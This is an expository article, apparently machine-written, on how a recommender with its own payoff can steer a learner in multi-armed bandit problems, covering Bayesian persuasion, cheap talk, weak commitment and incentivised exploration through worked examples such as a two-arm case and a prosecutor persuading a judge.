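# How a recommender with its own payoff can influence a learner in bandit problems

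## The learner, the recommender and their separate payoffs

In each round of a bandit problem, a learner picks one option from a fixed set without knowing how good each option is on average. It then sees only the reward of the option it picked. In many real cases, the learner gets advice from, for example, a shopping site, a broker, a fitness app or a professor writing a reference, and the adviser often has a stake in what the learner picks. How far such advice can move the learner's choices depends heavily on how the learner learns. It may use Bayesian reasoning about the adviser's motives, an algorithm that tracks the rewards of past choices, or a running judgement of how far to trust the adviser.

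### Bandit problems

The options are called arms because the problem is pictured as a gambler facing a row of slot machines (one-armed bandits) that look alike but pay differently. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the subject to Thompson's 1933 work and to medical trials, where a doctor wants to learn which treatment works while harming as few patients as possible. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) credits Robbins with introducing the problem in 1952. The basic version has K arms and T rounds. Each arm a has a fixed mean reward μ_a that the learner does not know. Pulling the arm yields a random reward between 0 and 1 with that mean.

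The problem is hard because the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulls, which is called bandit feedback. A news site that shows a reader one headline learns whether the reader clicked on it, but nothing about the headlines it left out. An investor who buys one stock, by contrast, can look up how every other stock did that day, which Slivkins calls full feedback. Under bandit feedback, the learner has to choose between exploiting, which means pulling the arm that looks best so far, and exploring, which means pulling another arm to improve its evidence, usually giving up some reward in the current round.

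Regret measures how well the learner handles the trade-off. If m is the mean of the best arm, regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T·m − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

the reward the learner would have expected from the best arm throughout, minus what it expects to collect. A learner that eventually finds the best arm has regret that grows more slowly than T, so that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

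Four rules for choosing arms come up often. The greedy rule pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. Epsilon-greedy does the same, except that with a small probability ε it picks an arm at random. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds a margin to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest total. An arm's margin shrinks as the learner pulls that arm more often. Thompson sampling starts from a prior belief about the arms, updates it by Bayes's rule, and pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best one.

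Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use two arms to show why the greedy rule is not enough. Arm 1 always pays 1/2. Arm 2 pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so it is better by 1/4 per round on average. The learner tries each arm once, then always chooses the arm with the higher average reward so far. With probability 1/4, the single trial of arm 2 pays nothing and the learner never tries it again. Its expected regret then grows by 1/4 in every remaining round. If the learner saw the rewards of both arms each round, it would soon correct the mistake. Epsilon-greedy avoids this problem and, with a well-chosen ε, keeps regret over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms. With K arms, UCB reduces regret to the order of √(KT), again ignoring logarithmic factors, and no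 rule can do substantially better in the worst case.

### Adding a recommender

An adviser who knew both arms could tell the stuck learner which one is better, but would have reason to keep quiet if it earned a commission on arm 1. Exploring means risking a lower reward, and a learner who would rather not take that risk has to rely on someone else's information, which lets a recommender influence its choices.

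Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, sets out a single round between the two parties in essentially these steps:

1. The recommender observes a signal, which may carry a great deal of information about the arms or very little.
2. The recommender sends the learner a message, which may be as simple as the name of an arm.
3. The learner reads the message and pulls an arm a.
4. The learner receives a reward with mean μ_a, and the recommender receives a payoff u_a.

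The learner's payoffs from the arms form a vector μ, and the recommender's form a separate vector u. In this basic form, the recommender cannot pull an arm, change what the arms pay or offer money. The signal, μ and u are drawn jointly from a distribution that both parties know, so the learner understands what kind of interest the recommender has and lacks only the information the recommender has seen.

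Agarwal, Niazadeh and Patil (2024), in *Misalignment, Learning, and Ranking*, describe the same separation on commercial platforms, where users choose the arms by their own preferences instead of leaving the choice to a bandit algorithm. The paper's examples are benign. Users of a fitness app drift towards easy workouts while the platform cares about their health, and students choose short, popular courses while the platform cares about their long-term education. But the adviser need not be the wiser party, since the two vectors can equally describe a shop that earns more on one brand of headphones.

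Research on recommenders with their own payoffs is split between economics and computer science. Economists study a sender and a receiver, under the headings of strategic communication, Bayesian persuasion and information design. Computer scientists study a principal and agents, or a platform and users, under headings such as incentivised exploration, online learning to rank and multi-agent reinforcement learning. The work also differs in aim in ways that aren't clear from the headings. Agarwal and colleagues point out that work on incentivised exploration implicitly assumes one particular kind of conflict, in which users want the arm that looks best on the evidence so far and the platform wants the arm that is truly best.

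### A two-arm example

In a simple example, arm 1 is equally likely to be good, with mean reward 0.8, or bad, with mean reward 0.2. Arm 2 has mean reward 0.4 in both cases. The recommender knows whether arm 1 is good, but the learner does not. The recommender earns 1 each time the learner pulls arm 2 and 0 otherwise.

| State of arm 1 | Probability | Learner's expected reward (arm 1, arm 2) | Recommender's payoff (arm 1, arm 2) |
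|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/2 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0, 1) |
| Bad | 1/2 | (0.2, 0.4) | (0, 1) |

Without a recommendation, the learner expects 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.4 from arm 2, so it prefers arm 1, while the recommender wants it to pull arm 2. By switching to arm 2, the learner gains 0.2 if arm 1 is bad and loses 0.4 if arm 1 is good. Slivkins treats the general version of this case and notes that it is interesting only when arm 2's expected reward lies strictly between the two possible values of arm 1. The learner would never switch to arm 2 if its expected reward were 0.1, whatever it heard about arm 1, and would pull arm 2 without a recommendation if its expected reward were 0.9.

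### Degrees of misalignment

Payoffs are misaligned when u ranks the arms differently from μ in at least some states. Two payoffs can differ a good deal in size and still be aligned. For example, a recommender that received the learner's reward plus a commission of 0.3 on arm 2 would value arm 2 at 0.7. It would still prefer arm 1 when arm 1 is good and arm 2 when arm 1 is bad, as the learner does, so it would have no reason to mislead the learner.

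This is the mild end of the scale, where the two rankings agree in every state. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies the purest form, in which a robot shares the reward of the person it helps. The robot is more than an adviser, since it may pull a different arm from the one the person asked for. Some difficulty remains even with shared interests, because the robot sees only the person's requests, never the reward, and has to infer from those requests which arms are good.

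Partial conflict arises when the commission is large enough to reverse the ranking of the arms in some states but not in others. If the commission rises to 0.5 and arm 1 can take a third value, 1.0, the recommender values arm 2 at 0.9. It then prefers the same arm as the learner when arm 1 is worth 1.0 or 0.2, but not when arm 1 is worth 0.8.

A recommender with a fixed favourite arm, as in the table above, wants the learner to pull that arm in every state. When arm 1 is bad, both want arm 2, so the recommender has something true and useful to tell the learner.

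The extreme case is direct opposition, where the recommender gains exactly what the learner loses, so u = −μ. Information never lowers the expected reward of a learner who reasons by Bayes's rule and knows how the recommender chooses its messages. Informative messages therefore never raise this recommender's expected payoff, and it can do no better than stay silent. This result depends on the learner's reasoning, because the same recommender could get a learner who followed its advice without question to pick the worst arm every time.

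These four degrees of alignment were chosen for convenience. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give a definition that compares any two cases directly. Preferences become more aligned if, at every belief, the sender still likes the receiver's choice at least as well as every alternative it used to rank below that choice. They find that closer alignment can make the sender communicate less. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, had found that signals become more informative as preferences grow more similar, but in a model where the sender cannot commit in advance.

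### Influence and its two benchmarks

Influence is the change, relative to a benchmark, in how often the learner pulls the recommender's favoured arm. One natural benchmark is silence. Kamenica and Gentzkow use it when they define the gain from a signal as the sender's expected payoff with the signal minus its expected payoff when the receiver learns nothing. Another benchmark is full disclosure, in which the recommender passes on everything it knows.

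A recommender's measured influence depends on whether the benchmark is silence or full disclosure. In a single round of the two-arm example, the learner always pulls arm 1 if the recommender is silent. Under full disclosure, it pulls arm 2 whenever arm 1 is bad, which is half the time, and its expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A recommender who tells the truth therefore has an influence of 50 percentage points relative to silence, all of it to the learner's benefit, but none relative to full disclosure. The comparison with silence measures what the recommender gains from its knowledge, while the comparison with full disclosure measures only what it gains by being selective about what it reveals. Over many rounds the two benchmarks converge, because a learner who keeps pulling arm 1 finds out for itself whether the arm is good.

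In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study a professor who recommends students to a recruiter. One student in three is strong. The recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from any hire. If the professor stays silent, the recruiter hires nobody, because the expected payoff from hiring a random student is negative. Under full disclosure, the recruiter hires only the strong third. Sreenivas and Larson then let both parties learn by a version of UCB that gives old observations less weight, over 200,000 interactions in each of 100 trials. The professor's average reward was 0.54, which means that the recruiter hired about 54 per cent of the students. The professor's influence was therefore about 54 percentage points relative to silence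 and 21 relative to full disclosure. The recruiter averaged 0.06 per student, compared with the 0.33 it would have earned under full disclosure.

### Four questions that separate the models

Two models with the same payoff vectors can produce very different results. Most of the differences arise from what the recommender knows, whether it can commit, whether it meets one learner repeatedly or many learners once each, and how the learner updates.

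In the two-arm example, the recommender knows the mean of arm 1. Often it knows less, or knows something else. In Slivkins's account of incentivised exploration, nobody knows how good the arms are at the start, and the principal comes to know more than any single user only by collecting earlier users' results. The recommender in *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) sees one component of an arm's payoff that users cannot see, but it never observes the payoffs themselves and can learn only from users' choices. The platform that Agarwal and colleagues study knows what its users like but does not know its own payoffs until users click.

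A signalling scheme fixes the probability of each message for each thing the recommender may know. In the two-arm example, a scheme is two numbers, the probability of recommending arm 2 when arm 1 is good and the probability when arm 1 is bad. A recommender with commitment chooses these numbers in advance, and the learner knows them before any message arrives. Without commitment, a recommender who earns on arm 2 in both states would recommend it in both states, and a learner who realizes this has no reason to follow the recommendation. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that commitment is a strong assumption, but say it roughly holds in some settings, such as schools with fixed grading policies and drug companies that must register a trial before they run it. They also prove that a sender can never gain more without commitment than with it, so results under commitment give an upper bound on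 what the recommender can gain without it, at least when the learner is Bayesian.

A user who reads one message and leaves cares only about that round's reward, so they won't explore to help later users. They also have no past experience with the recommender to judge it by. A learner who stays for many rounds can check advice against results, and can give up some reward now to learn something useful for later. The recruiter in Sreenivas and Larson's simulations stays in this way, and the professor keeps each scheme fixed for 50 interactions.

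Learners also differ in how they update. A Bayesian learner infers what a message implies, given the scheme, and follows a recommendation only if doing so is its best choice given that inference. This requirement is the obedience constraint, which computer scientists call Bayesian incentive compatibility. Other learners never reason about the scheme. Some follow algorithms that guarantee low regret whatever the recommender does. Others, like the users in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), keep a running estimate of each action's payoff after each recommendation, and follow a recommendation only if the recommended action has the highest estimate. In that paper, a "misaligned" recommendation is one that the user has learned not to follow, so the term describes the user's experience rather than anyone's payoffs.

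Even when the learner and the recommender have identical interests, the outcome can depend on the learner's rule. Chan and colleagues consider a learner who repeats an arm after a reward of 1 and switches at random after a reward of 0. Alone, this learner wastes a fixed share of rounds on worse arms, however long the problem runs. If a suitable robot pulls the arms in response to the learner's requests, the pair can match the lowest regret that any bandit rule achieves, because each request reveals the previous reward. With a greedy learner, whose rule seems more sensible, the pair can settle permanently on the worse arm if the robot simply pulls whichever arm the learner has requested most often.

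## One recommendation to a rational learner: Bayesian persuasion

When a Bayesian learner gets one message and makes one choice, the recommender can influence that choice only by changing the learner's beliefs about the arms. Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out how much a sender with commitment can gain in this way. Under their model, called Bayesian persuasion, the recommender in the two-arm example can get the learner to pull arm 2 three times out of four, even though the learner knows the recommender's motive and would never pull that arm without advice.

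### Beliefs that average to the prior

The model starts with a prior, the probability that both parties give to each possible state of the world at the outset. In the two-arm example, it is 1/2 for arm 1 being good and 1/2 for it being bad. Because the learner knows the signalling scheme, it can use Bayes's rule to work out its posterior, the probability of each state given the message. If π(s | good) is the probability of message s when arm 1 is good, then

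Pr(good | s) = π(s | good)·Pr(good) / [π(s | good)·Pr(good) + π(s | bad)·Pr(bad)].

The learner pulls the arm with the higher expected reward at that posterior.

The posteriors, weighted by how often the scheme leads to each, must average to the prior. If one message lowers the learner's opinion of arm 1, another must therefore raise it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility and prove that it is the only restriction, so the recommender can choose any set of posteriors that averages to the prior and then work out messages that produce it.

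The recommender can gain because the learner's choice changes abruptly with its belief. Let b be the probability the learner gives to arm 1 being good. Arm 1's expected reward is 0.2 + 0.6b, which exceeds arm 2's 0.4 whenever b is above 1/3. At the prior of 1/2 the learner already pulls arm 1, so the recommender loses nothing by sending a message that raises b. A message that lowers b to 1/3 makes the learner willing to switch to arm 2.

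We can find the best scheme from a graph of the recommender's expected payoff against b. The payoff is 1 for b up to 1/3 and 0 above that, assuming, as Kamenica and Gentzkow do, that an indifferent learner does what the recommender prefers. The concave envelope is the lowest concave curve that never falls below this graph. It stays at 1 until b = 1/3 and then falls in a straight line to 0 at b = 1. Its height at the prior, b = 1/2, is the highest expected payoff the recommender can get, (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.75. The best scheme produces the posteriors at the two ends of the sloping line, 1/3 and 1.

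The same method works for the other degrees of misalignment. If the recommender shares the learner's reward, the graph is convex, so full disclosure is best. If the recommender is directly opposed to the learner, the graph is concave, so revealing nothing is best. If the recommender has a fixed favourite arm, the graph is a step, which is neither convex nor concave, and the best scheme reveals part of the truth.

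### Why naming an arm is enough

A recommender could send star ratings, test results or long reviews. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that it can do just as well by only naming an arm, and Slivkins gives the corresponding result for bandit problems. Suppose a scheme has five possible messages, and the learner pulls arm 2 after three of them and arm 1 after the other two. The recommender can replace the first three with "pull arm 2" and the other two with "pull arm 1". A learner told "pull arm 2" knows only that the old scheme would have sent one of the three. Arm 2 was its best choice after each of them, so it is also the best choice on average across them. The same reasoning applies to arm 1, so the learner chooses as before and both parties' expected payoffs stay the same.

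The recommendations must still satisfy the obedience constraint. Let q_B be the probability of recommending arm 2 when arm 1 is bad, and q_G the probability when arm 1 is good. By switching to arm 2 the learner gains 0.2 in the bad state and loses 0.4 in the good one, so it follows the recommendation if

½·q_B·0.2 − ½·q_G·0.4 ≥ 0, or equivalently q_G ≤ q_B/2.

For every recommendation that lowers the learner's reward by 0.4, there must be at least two that raise it by 0.2. Slivkins shows that the recommendation of arm 1 needs no separate check, because the learner preferred arm 1 to begin with. With more than two arms, there is one such inequality for each pair of arms. The inequalities and the recommender's expected payoff are linear in the scheme's probabilities, so linear programming can find the best scheme.

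This reduction assumes that the recommender can commit to a policy and that the learner updates beliefs by Bayes's rule and maximises expected reward. Slivkins notes that real people may dislike risk, reason only approximately or be reluctant to follow a recommendation without supporting evidence. Such people might respond differently to a detailed review and a bare "pull arm 2", even if a Bayesian learner would treat the two alike.

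### The best scheme in the two-arm example

The recommender maximizes ½·q_B + ½·q_G subject to q_G ≤ q_B/2. The solution is q_B = 1 and q_G = 1/2, so the recommender recommends arm 2 every time arm 1 is bad and half the time when arm 1 is good.

In 100 separate encounters with new learners, arm 1 would be bad in about 50, and the recommender would name arm 2 in all of those. In the other 50, where arm 1 is good, the recommender would name arm 2 in 25 and arm 1 in 25. Arm 1 is therefore good in 25 of the 75 cases where the learner hears "pull arm 2". Arm 1's expected reward in those cases is (1/3)·0.8 + (2/3)·0.2 = 0.4, the same as arm 2's, so the learner has no reason to refuse. When the learner hears "pull arm 1", it knows that arm 1 is good.

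| Scheme | Probability of pulling arm 2 | Learner's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0.5 |
| Full disclosure | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Best scheme for the recommender | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The recommender's influence is 75 percentage points relative to silence and 25 relative to full disclosure. Its payoff of 0.75 is the example's commitment value, the most it could earn per round by committing to a scheme when the learner responds optimally. The learner earns 0.75·0.4 + 0.25·0.8 = 0.5, the same as without advice. It gains nothing because whenever it hears "pull arm 2", it would do equally well by pulling arm 1. The learner understands the scheme and knows that a third of the recommendations to pull arm 2 are against its interest, but it can't tell which ones.

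Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has the same structure. A prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent, so the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants despite knowing that 70 per cent of all defendants are innocent. The same calculation applies to the professor and recruiter in Sreenivas and Larson's simulations. A professor who could commit to a recommendation scheme when facing a Bayesian recruiter would get two thirds of the students hired, compared with 54 per cent in the simulations.

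Slivkins gives a general formula for two arms. Suppose arm 1 is worth either v_L or v_H, with a prior expectation of m₁. Arm 2's prior expectation is m₂, which lies between v_L and m₁, and the recommender's information says nothing about it. The highest probability with which the recommender can get the learner to pull arm 2 is

(v_H − m₁)/(v_H − m₂).

To see why, let p be the probability that the learner pulls arm 2. When it does, its expectation of arm 1 must be at most m₂, since otherwise it would pull arm 1. When it pulls arm 1, its expectation of arm 1 is at most v_H. These expectations must average to m₁, so m₁ ≤ p·m₂ + (1 − p)·v_H, and rearranging gives the formula as an upper limit on p. The recommender reaches the limit by always recommending arm 2 when arm 1 is worth v_L, and recommending it when arm 1 is worth v_H just often enough that a learner who is told to pull arm 2 expects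 arm 1 to be worth m₂. In the example, the limit is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.75. Under Slivkins's assumption that an indifferent learner pulls arm 1, the recommender can get as close to the limit as it likes but can't reach it. With q_G = 0.49, for instance, the learner strictly prefers to obey and pulls arm 2 with probability 0.745.

Under full disclosure the probability is (v_H − m₁)/(v_H − v_L), which differs only in the denominator. Selective advice therefore adds most when arm 2 is already nearly as attractive as arm 1. If arm 2 were worth 0.45, the learner would pull it 86 per cent of the time under the best scheme, compared with 55 per cent if it were worth 0.25. Full disclosure achieves 50 per cent in both cases.

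### What happens without commitment

The best scheme requires the recommender to name arm 1 a quarter of the time, although it earns nothing from that arm. The law sometimes enforces this kind of restraint, but few shops are legally required to recommend the brand that earns them less. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused.

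Economists call communication cheap talk when messages have no direct effect on payoffs, commit nobody to anything and cannot be verified. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender's information is a number, and in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals the number falls in. The message conveys some information because the sender's preferences depend on the number. In the two-arm example, the recommender wants arm 2 in both states, so no cheap-talk message from it can change the learner's choice.

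In equilibrium, every message the recommender uses must lead to the same probability of pulling arm 2, because otherwise the recommender would send only the messages with the highest probability. If this common probability were above zero, the learner would have to be willing to pull arm 2 after every message, so its belief b would always be at most 1/3. But its beliefs must average to 1/2, so the probability is zero and the learner always pulls arm 1.

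Without commitment, the recommender's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0, while the learner still expects 0.5. Full disclosure would be better for both, giving the recommender 0.5 and the learner 0.6. But whenever arm 1 was good, the recommender would break a promise to be honest.

Some senders with a known bias avoid this failure. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) find that a sender whose preferences do not depend on the state can still gain if it has more than one way of doing better than the receiver's default choice. In their main example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75 per cent sure that it is good. The think tank earns 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and nothing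 from the status quo.

If the lawmaker took the think tank's advice at face value, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. But there is an equilibrium in which it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. A recommendation of reform 2 then makes the lawmaker exactly 75 per cent sure that reform 2 is good, and the lawmaker passes it only half the time. The think tank expects a payoff of 1 from recommending either reform, so it has no reason to deviate. The lawmaker can believe a recommendation of reform 1 because the think tank has made its recommendation of reform 2 less informative. The think tank's average payoff is 1, compared with 0 under silence and about 1.67 with commitment.

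On the graph, commitment lets a sender join any two points with a straight line, whereas cheap talk allows only horizontal lines, because every message must give the sender the same payoff. In the two-arm example, no horizontal line above zero passes over the prior. Lipnowski and Ravid also analyse a salesperson who earns the same from any sale. If the products' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, this salesperson can credibly name the best product. The headphone shop would be in a similar position if it earned the same margin on every brand, but its advice is suspect because it earns a higher margin on one of them.

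### Weaker forms of commitment

Most recommenders fall between full commitment and cheap talk. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) suppose that the sender's announced scheme determines the message only with some probability. Otherwise the sender learns the state and chooses the message freely, and the receiver cannot tell which has happened.

In the two-arm example, the recommender in their model keeps either all of its influence or none. If the scheme holds at least half the time, the recommender can still achieve 0.75 by announcing a more honest scheme, which offsets the occasions when it will name arm 2 regardless. At exactly one half, the announced scheme must be completely honest. Below that, no announcement is honest enough, so the recommender has no influence. Lipnowski and colleagues show that whenever commitment has any value, a sudden collapse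 like this occurs at some prior and some level of credibility. Weaker credibility can also help the receiver. In their example, a firm decides how much to invest after reading a central bank's report, which a political leader may have influenced. The firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3 when the chance that the report is independent falls from 1 to 2/3, because the leader has to commission a more informative report to be believed. The learner in the two-arm example doesn't benefit, earning 0.5 at every level of credibility.

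Public statistics can sometimes replace commitment. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, consider a receiver who cannot see how the sender chooses its messages but can see how often it sends each message, as an employer can see a university's grade distribution. The sender can then cheat only by swapping messages between states without changing the totals. A recommender who earns 1 from arm 2 in both states gains nothing from a swap, so a learner who sees that 75 per cent of recommendations are for arm 2 can find the best scheme credible.

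This result is fragile because cheating would not change the recommender's payoff. If the recommender earned even slightly more from arm 2 when arm 1 was good, it would recommend arm 2 more often in that state, where doing so hurts the learner, and less often when arm 1 was bad. Lin and Liu's used-car dealer has this incentive. The dealer prefers selling any car to keeping it, but gains more from selling a bad car because an unsold good car is worth more. It would therefore fail the good cars and pass an equal number of bad ones, and buyers who anticipate this buy nothing.

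A recommender may also be able to show evidence. Commitment normally guarantees that the receiver knows what information the sender gathered, that the sender reveals all of it, and that the sender cannot fake it. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) keeps only the last guarantee. In its model, the sender privately runs tests and chooses which results to show, and the receiver does not know how many tests were run. If the sender can always run at least one test and its preferences do not depend on the state, there is an equilibrium in which it earns as much as it would with full commitment.

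A simplified version of the two-arm example illustrates this. The learner knows that the recommender can run exactly two tests. Each test favours arm 2 whenever arm 1 is bad, and 29 per cent of the time when arm 1 is good. The recommender runs both and shows a favourable result if it gets one. When arm 1 is good, it gets at least one favourable result about half the time, matching q_G = 1/2 in the best scheme. The learner discounts the result because it knows that the recommender is picking the better of two, so each test has to be stricter than a single published test would.

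Arieli and Stewart show that such an equilibrium exists, but not that the two parties will end up in it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) shows that the sender earns its commitment payoff in every equilibrium unless both this payoff exceeds what the sender would get from full disclosure and the receiver is unsure how many more tests the sender could run. The two-arm example meets the first condition, since 0.75 exceeds 0.5, so a recommender whose testing budget is unknown to the learner cannot be sure of getting 0.75. These results don't help a recommender who only names an arm, because the learner then has nothing to verify.

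### What each side has to know

Even with full commitment, standard persuasion assumes that both parties know the possible states, actions and messages, the prior, both payoff functions and the scheme (*Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, 2026). Only the actual state is hidden from the receiver.

A small disagreement about the prior can wipe out the recommender's influence, because the best scheme leaves the learner exactly indifferent. Suppose the learner thinks arm 1 is good with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5. It will then follow a recommendation of arm 2 only if q_G is below about 0.41. If the recommender keeps q_G at 1/2, its influence falls from 75 percentage points to zero, because the learner ignores every recommendation. If it lowers q_G to 0.4 as a precaution, it still gets arm 2 pulled 70 per cent of the time, only 5 percentage points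 less than the best scheme achieves when the priors agree.

A recommender who doesn't know what the learner believes or wants can learn what it needs by experiment, given enough rounds. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for a sender who knows neither the prior nor the receiver's payoffs, and sees only the state and the receiver's action in each round. The sender's total loss over T rounds, compared with using the best scheme from the start, grows only on the order of √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm does not need to estimate the prior and the payoffs separately, because the obedience constraint depends only on their products. In the two-arm example, the recommender would need to find only the value of q_G at which the learner stops following its recommendations. The receiver in this model still knows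 the prior and each round's scheme, and always picks the best action for that round.

The learner may also have other sources of information. In an example from Vurankaya and Topcu's *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), customers check a review site that the marketing platform cannot see. Suppose the learner in the two-arm example reads a review that is right 60 per cent of the time about whether arm 1 is good. With q_G = 1/2, a favourable review of arm 1 makes the learner reject a recommendation of arm 2. The recommender's best response is to lower q_G to 1/3, so that the learner obeys whatever the review says, and arm 2's share falls from 75 to 67 per cent. This assumes the recommender knows how accurate the review is. Vurankaya and Topcu's algorithm has to learn that accuracy from the receiver's choices, and its loss grows on the order of T^(3/4), again ignoring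 logarithmic factors.

The assumption that the learner knows the scheme is harder to drop, because the learner needs the scheme to interpret each message. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies a receiver who estimates the scheme from past messages and acts as though the estimate were correct. A learner who gets a single message has no past messages of its own to use. Unless someone else can tell it how the recommender behaves, it can only infer the scheme from the recommender's payoffs, as in cheap talk.

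## A stream of one-time users: incentivised exploration with a self-interested recommender

Review sites, shops and navigation apps advise many people who each take one recommendation and move on. Each user is in the same position as the learner who gets a single message. But the recommender now knows only what it has learned from earlier users' results, so its advice to one user determines what it can tell the next.

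*Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) sets out the basic version of this problem. Users arrive one at a time, and each picks one of two arms, collects its reward and leaves. They know their place in line but not what earlier users chose or earned. A planner sees all of this and wants to maximise the average reward. Users prefer to exploit because exploring would benefit only later users, and the planner can use only advice to get some of them to explore.

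Waze, the navigation app, faces this problem because it can measure how fast a route is only when somebody drives it. Its president has said that it sometimes sends a driver down a route because it has no information about that route. Kremer and colleagues also discuss the travel site TripAdvisor. They treat it as a benevolent planner because it earns its money from advertising, so it needs visitors, and it attracts them by serving them well. This argument is less convincing for a site that earns a commission on bookings. They also report that the top-ranked hotel in a market gets 11 per cent more bookings a month than the second, which suggests how much such a site could gain by ranking hotels in its own interest.

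### Why telling users everything fails

If the recommender publishes every past result, the users together follow a Bayesian version of the greedy rule and may never try the second arm. Slivkins proves that the probability of never trying it is at least m₁ − m₂, the difference between the two arms' prior expected rewards.

The proof tracks arm 1's expected lead over arm 2 as results come in. The lead starts at m₁ − m₂, and new results can raise or lower it but cannot change it on average. A user tries arm 2 only once the lead has fallen to zero or below. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the lead can never exceed 1. For the average to stay at m₁ − m₂, the probability that nobody tries arm 2 must therefore be at least m₁ − m₂.

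Changing arm 2 in the two-arm example shows what users lose. Arm 1 is still worth 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, but arm 2 is now worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, independently of arm 1. Its expected reward is still 0.4. Each arm gives the same reward on every pull, so one pull reveals its value. User 1 pulls arm 1. If it gives 0.2, user 2 tries arm 2, and everyone afterwards knows which arm is better. If it gives 0.8, nobody ever tries arm 2, although it would be the better arm 40 per cent of the time. The probability that arm 2 remains untried is 1/2, well above the 0.1 that the theorem guarantees.

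Kremer and colleagues show that a planner can get users to explore more by revealing less. In their example, the value of arm 1 is uniformly distributed between −1 and 5, and that of arm 2 between −5 and 5. The prior means are 2 and 0, so user 1 picks arm 1. If the planner published user 1's result, user 2 would try arm 2 only if arm 1's value was below 0, which happens one time in six. Suppose the planner instead recommends arm 2 whenever arm 1's value is 1 or less, and reveals nothing else. Arm 1 is worth 0 on average in those cases, the same as arm 2, so user 2 is willing to follow the recommendation. This doubles the chance of exploration to one in three.

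User 3 is easier to persuade, because a recommendation of arm 2 may now mean that user 2 tried it and found it better. The planner can therefore send user 3 to explore for some arm 1 payoffs above 1. The obedience constraint in Kremer and colleagues' paper gives an upper limit of about 2.46 for these payoffs. They report 3.23, but their calculation includes gains from cases where arm 2 turned out worse and the planner would not recommend it. With the corrected figures, users 4 and 5 extend the range of payoffs further, and user 6 can cover the rest.

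Under the best policy in their model, the planner asks the earliest users to explore when arm 1 has done badly, since they have least to lose by leaving it, and later users when arm 1 has done better. If few users remain, the planner stops exploring when arm 1's value is above a certain level, because too few people would benefit. The number of explorers stays below a fixed limit however many users there are, so the average loss compared with a planner who could give orders shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

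### Hidden persuasion

Slivkins presents a general method called hidden persuasion, which hides a small amount of exploration among many recommendations that serve the user. It starts from the posterior gap,

g = E[μ₂ − μ₁ | what the recommender has seen],

which is how much better arm 2 looks than arm 1 on the recommender's evidence. After user 1's pull in the two-arm example, g is +0.2 if arm 1 is bad and −0.4 if it is good, each with probability 1/2.

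For each new user, the recommender picks one of two branches at random:

1. With probability ε it explores, naming whichever arm it wants the user to pull.
2. With probability 1 − ε it exploits, naming the arm that looks better on its evidence, which is arm 2 only if g is positive.

The user learns which arm is recommended but not which branch chose it. The exploring branch must not use information that the exploiting branch lacks. Otherwise the recommender could, for example, recommend arm 2 knowing it was worthless, and the user would lose more than g indicates.

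A user told to pull arm 2 has to weigh the two possibilities. Let A be the average gain from arm 2 over the cases where g is positive, counting all other cases as zero, and let B be the corresponding average loss over the cases where g is negative. In the example, A = ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 and B = ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. The exploiting branch contributes (1 − ε)A to the user's expected gain, and the exploring branch costs at most εB. The user follows the recommendation if

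(1 − ε)A − εB > 0, or equivalently ε < A/(A + B).

This gives 1/3 in the example. Slivkins then simplifies the condition. Since B exceeds A by exactly m₁ − m₂, the sum A + B equals 2A + (m₁ − m₂), which cannot be more than 3 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. It is therefore always safe to choose

ε < A/3,

which gives about 0.033 in the example, or one user in 30.

The exact limit on ε is 0.5 if the exploring branch always names arm 2. The branch then also names arm 2 when arm 1 is bad, which benefits the user. Including this gain changes the condition to A − εB > 0, so ε must be below 0.1/0.2. The general bound is 15 times smaller for two reasons. First, it ignores the gains in the exploring branch, which lowers the limit from 1/2 to 1/3. This is the exact limit for the least favourable target, an exploring branch that names arm 2 only when arm 1 is good. Second, it replaces A + B, which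 is 0.3, with 3, and this lowers the limit by another factor of ten. At ε = 0.033, user 2 pulls arm 2 about 52 per cent of the time, barely more than under full disclosure. As ε approaches 0.5, the share approaches 75 per cent and the policy approaches the best persuasion scheme for a single round.

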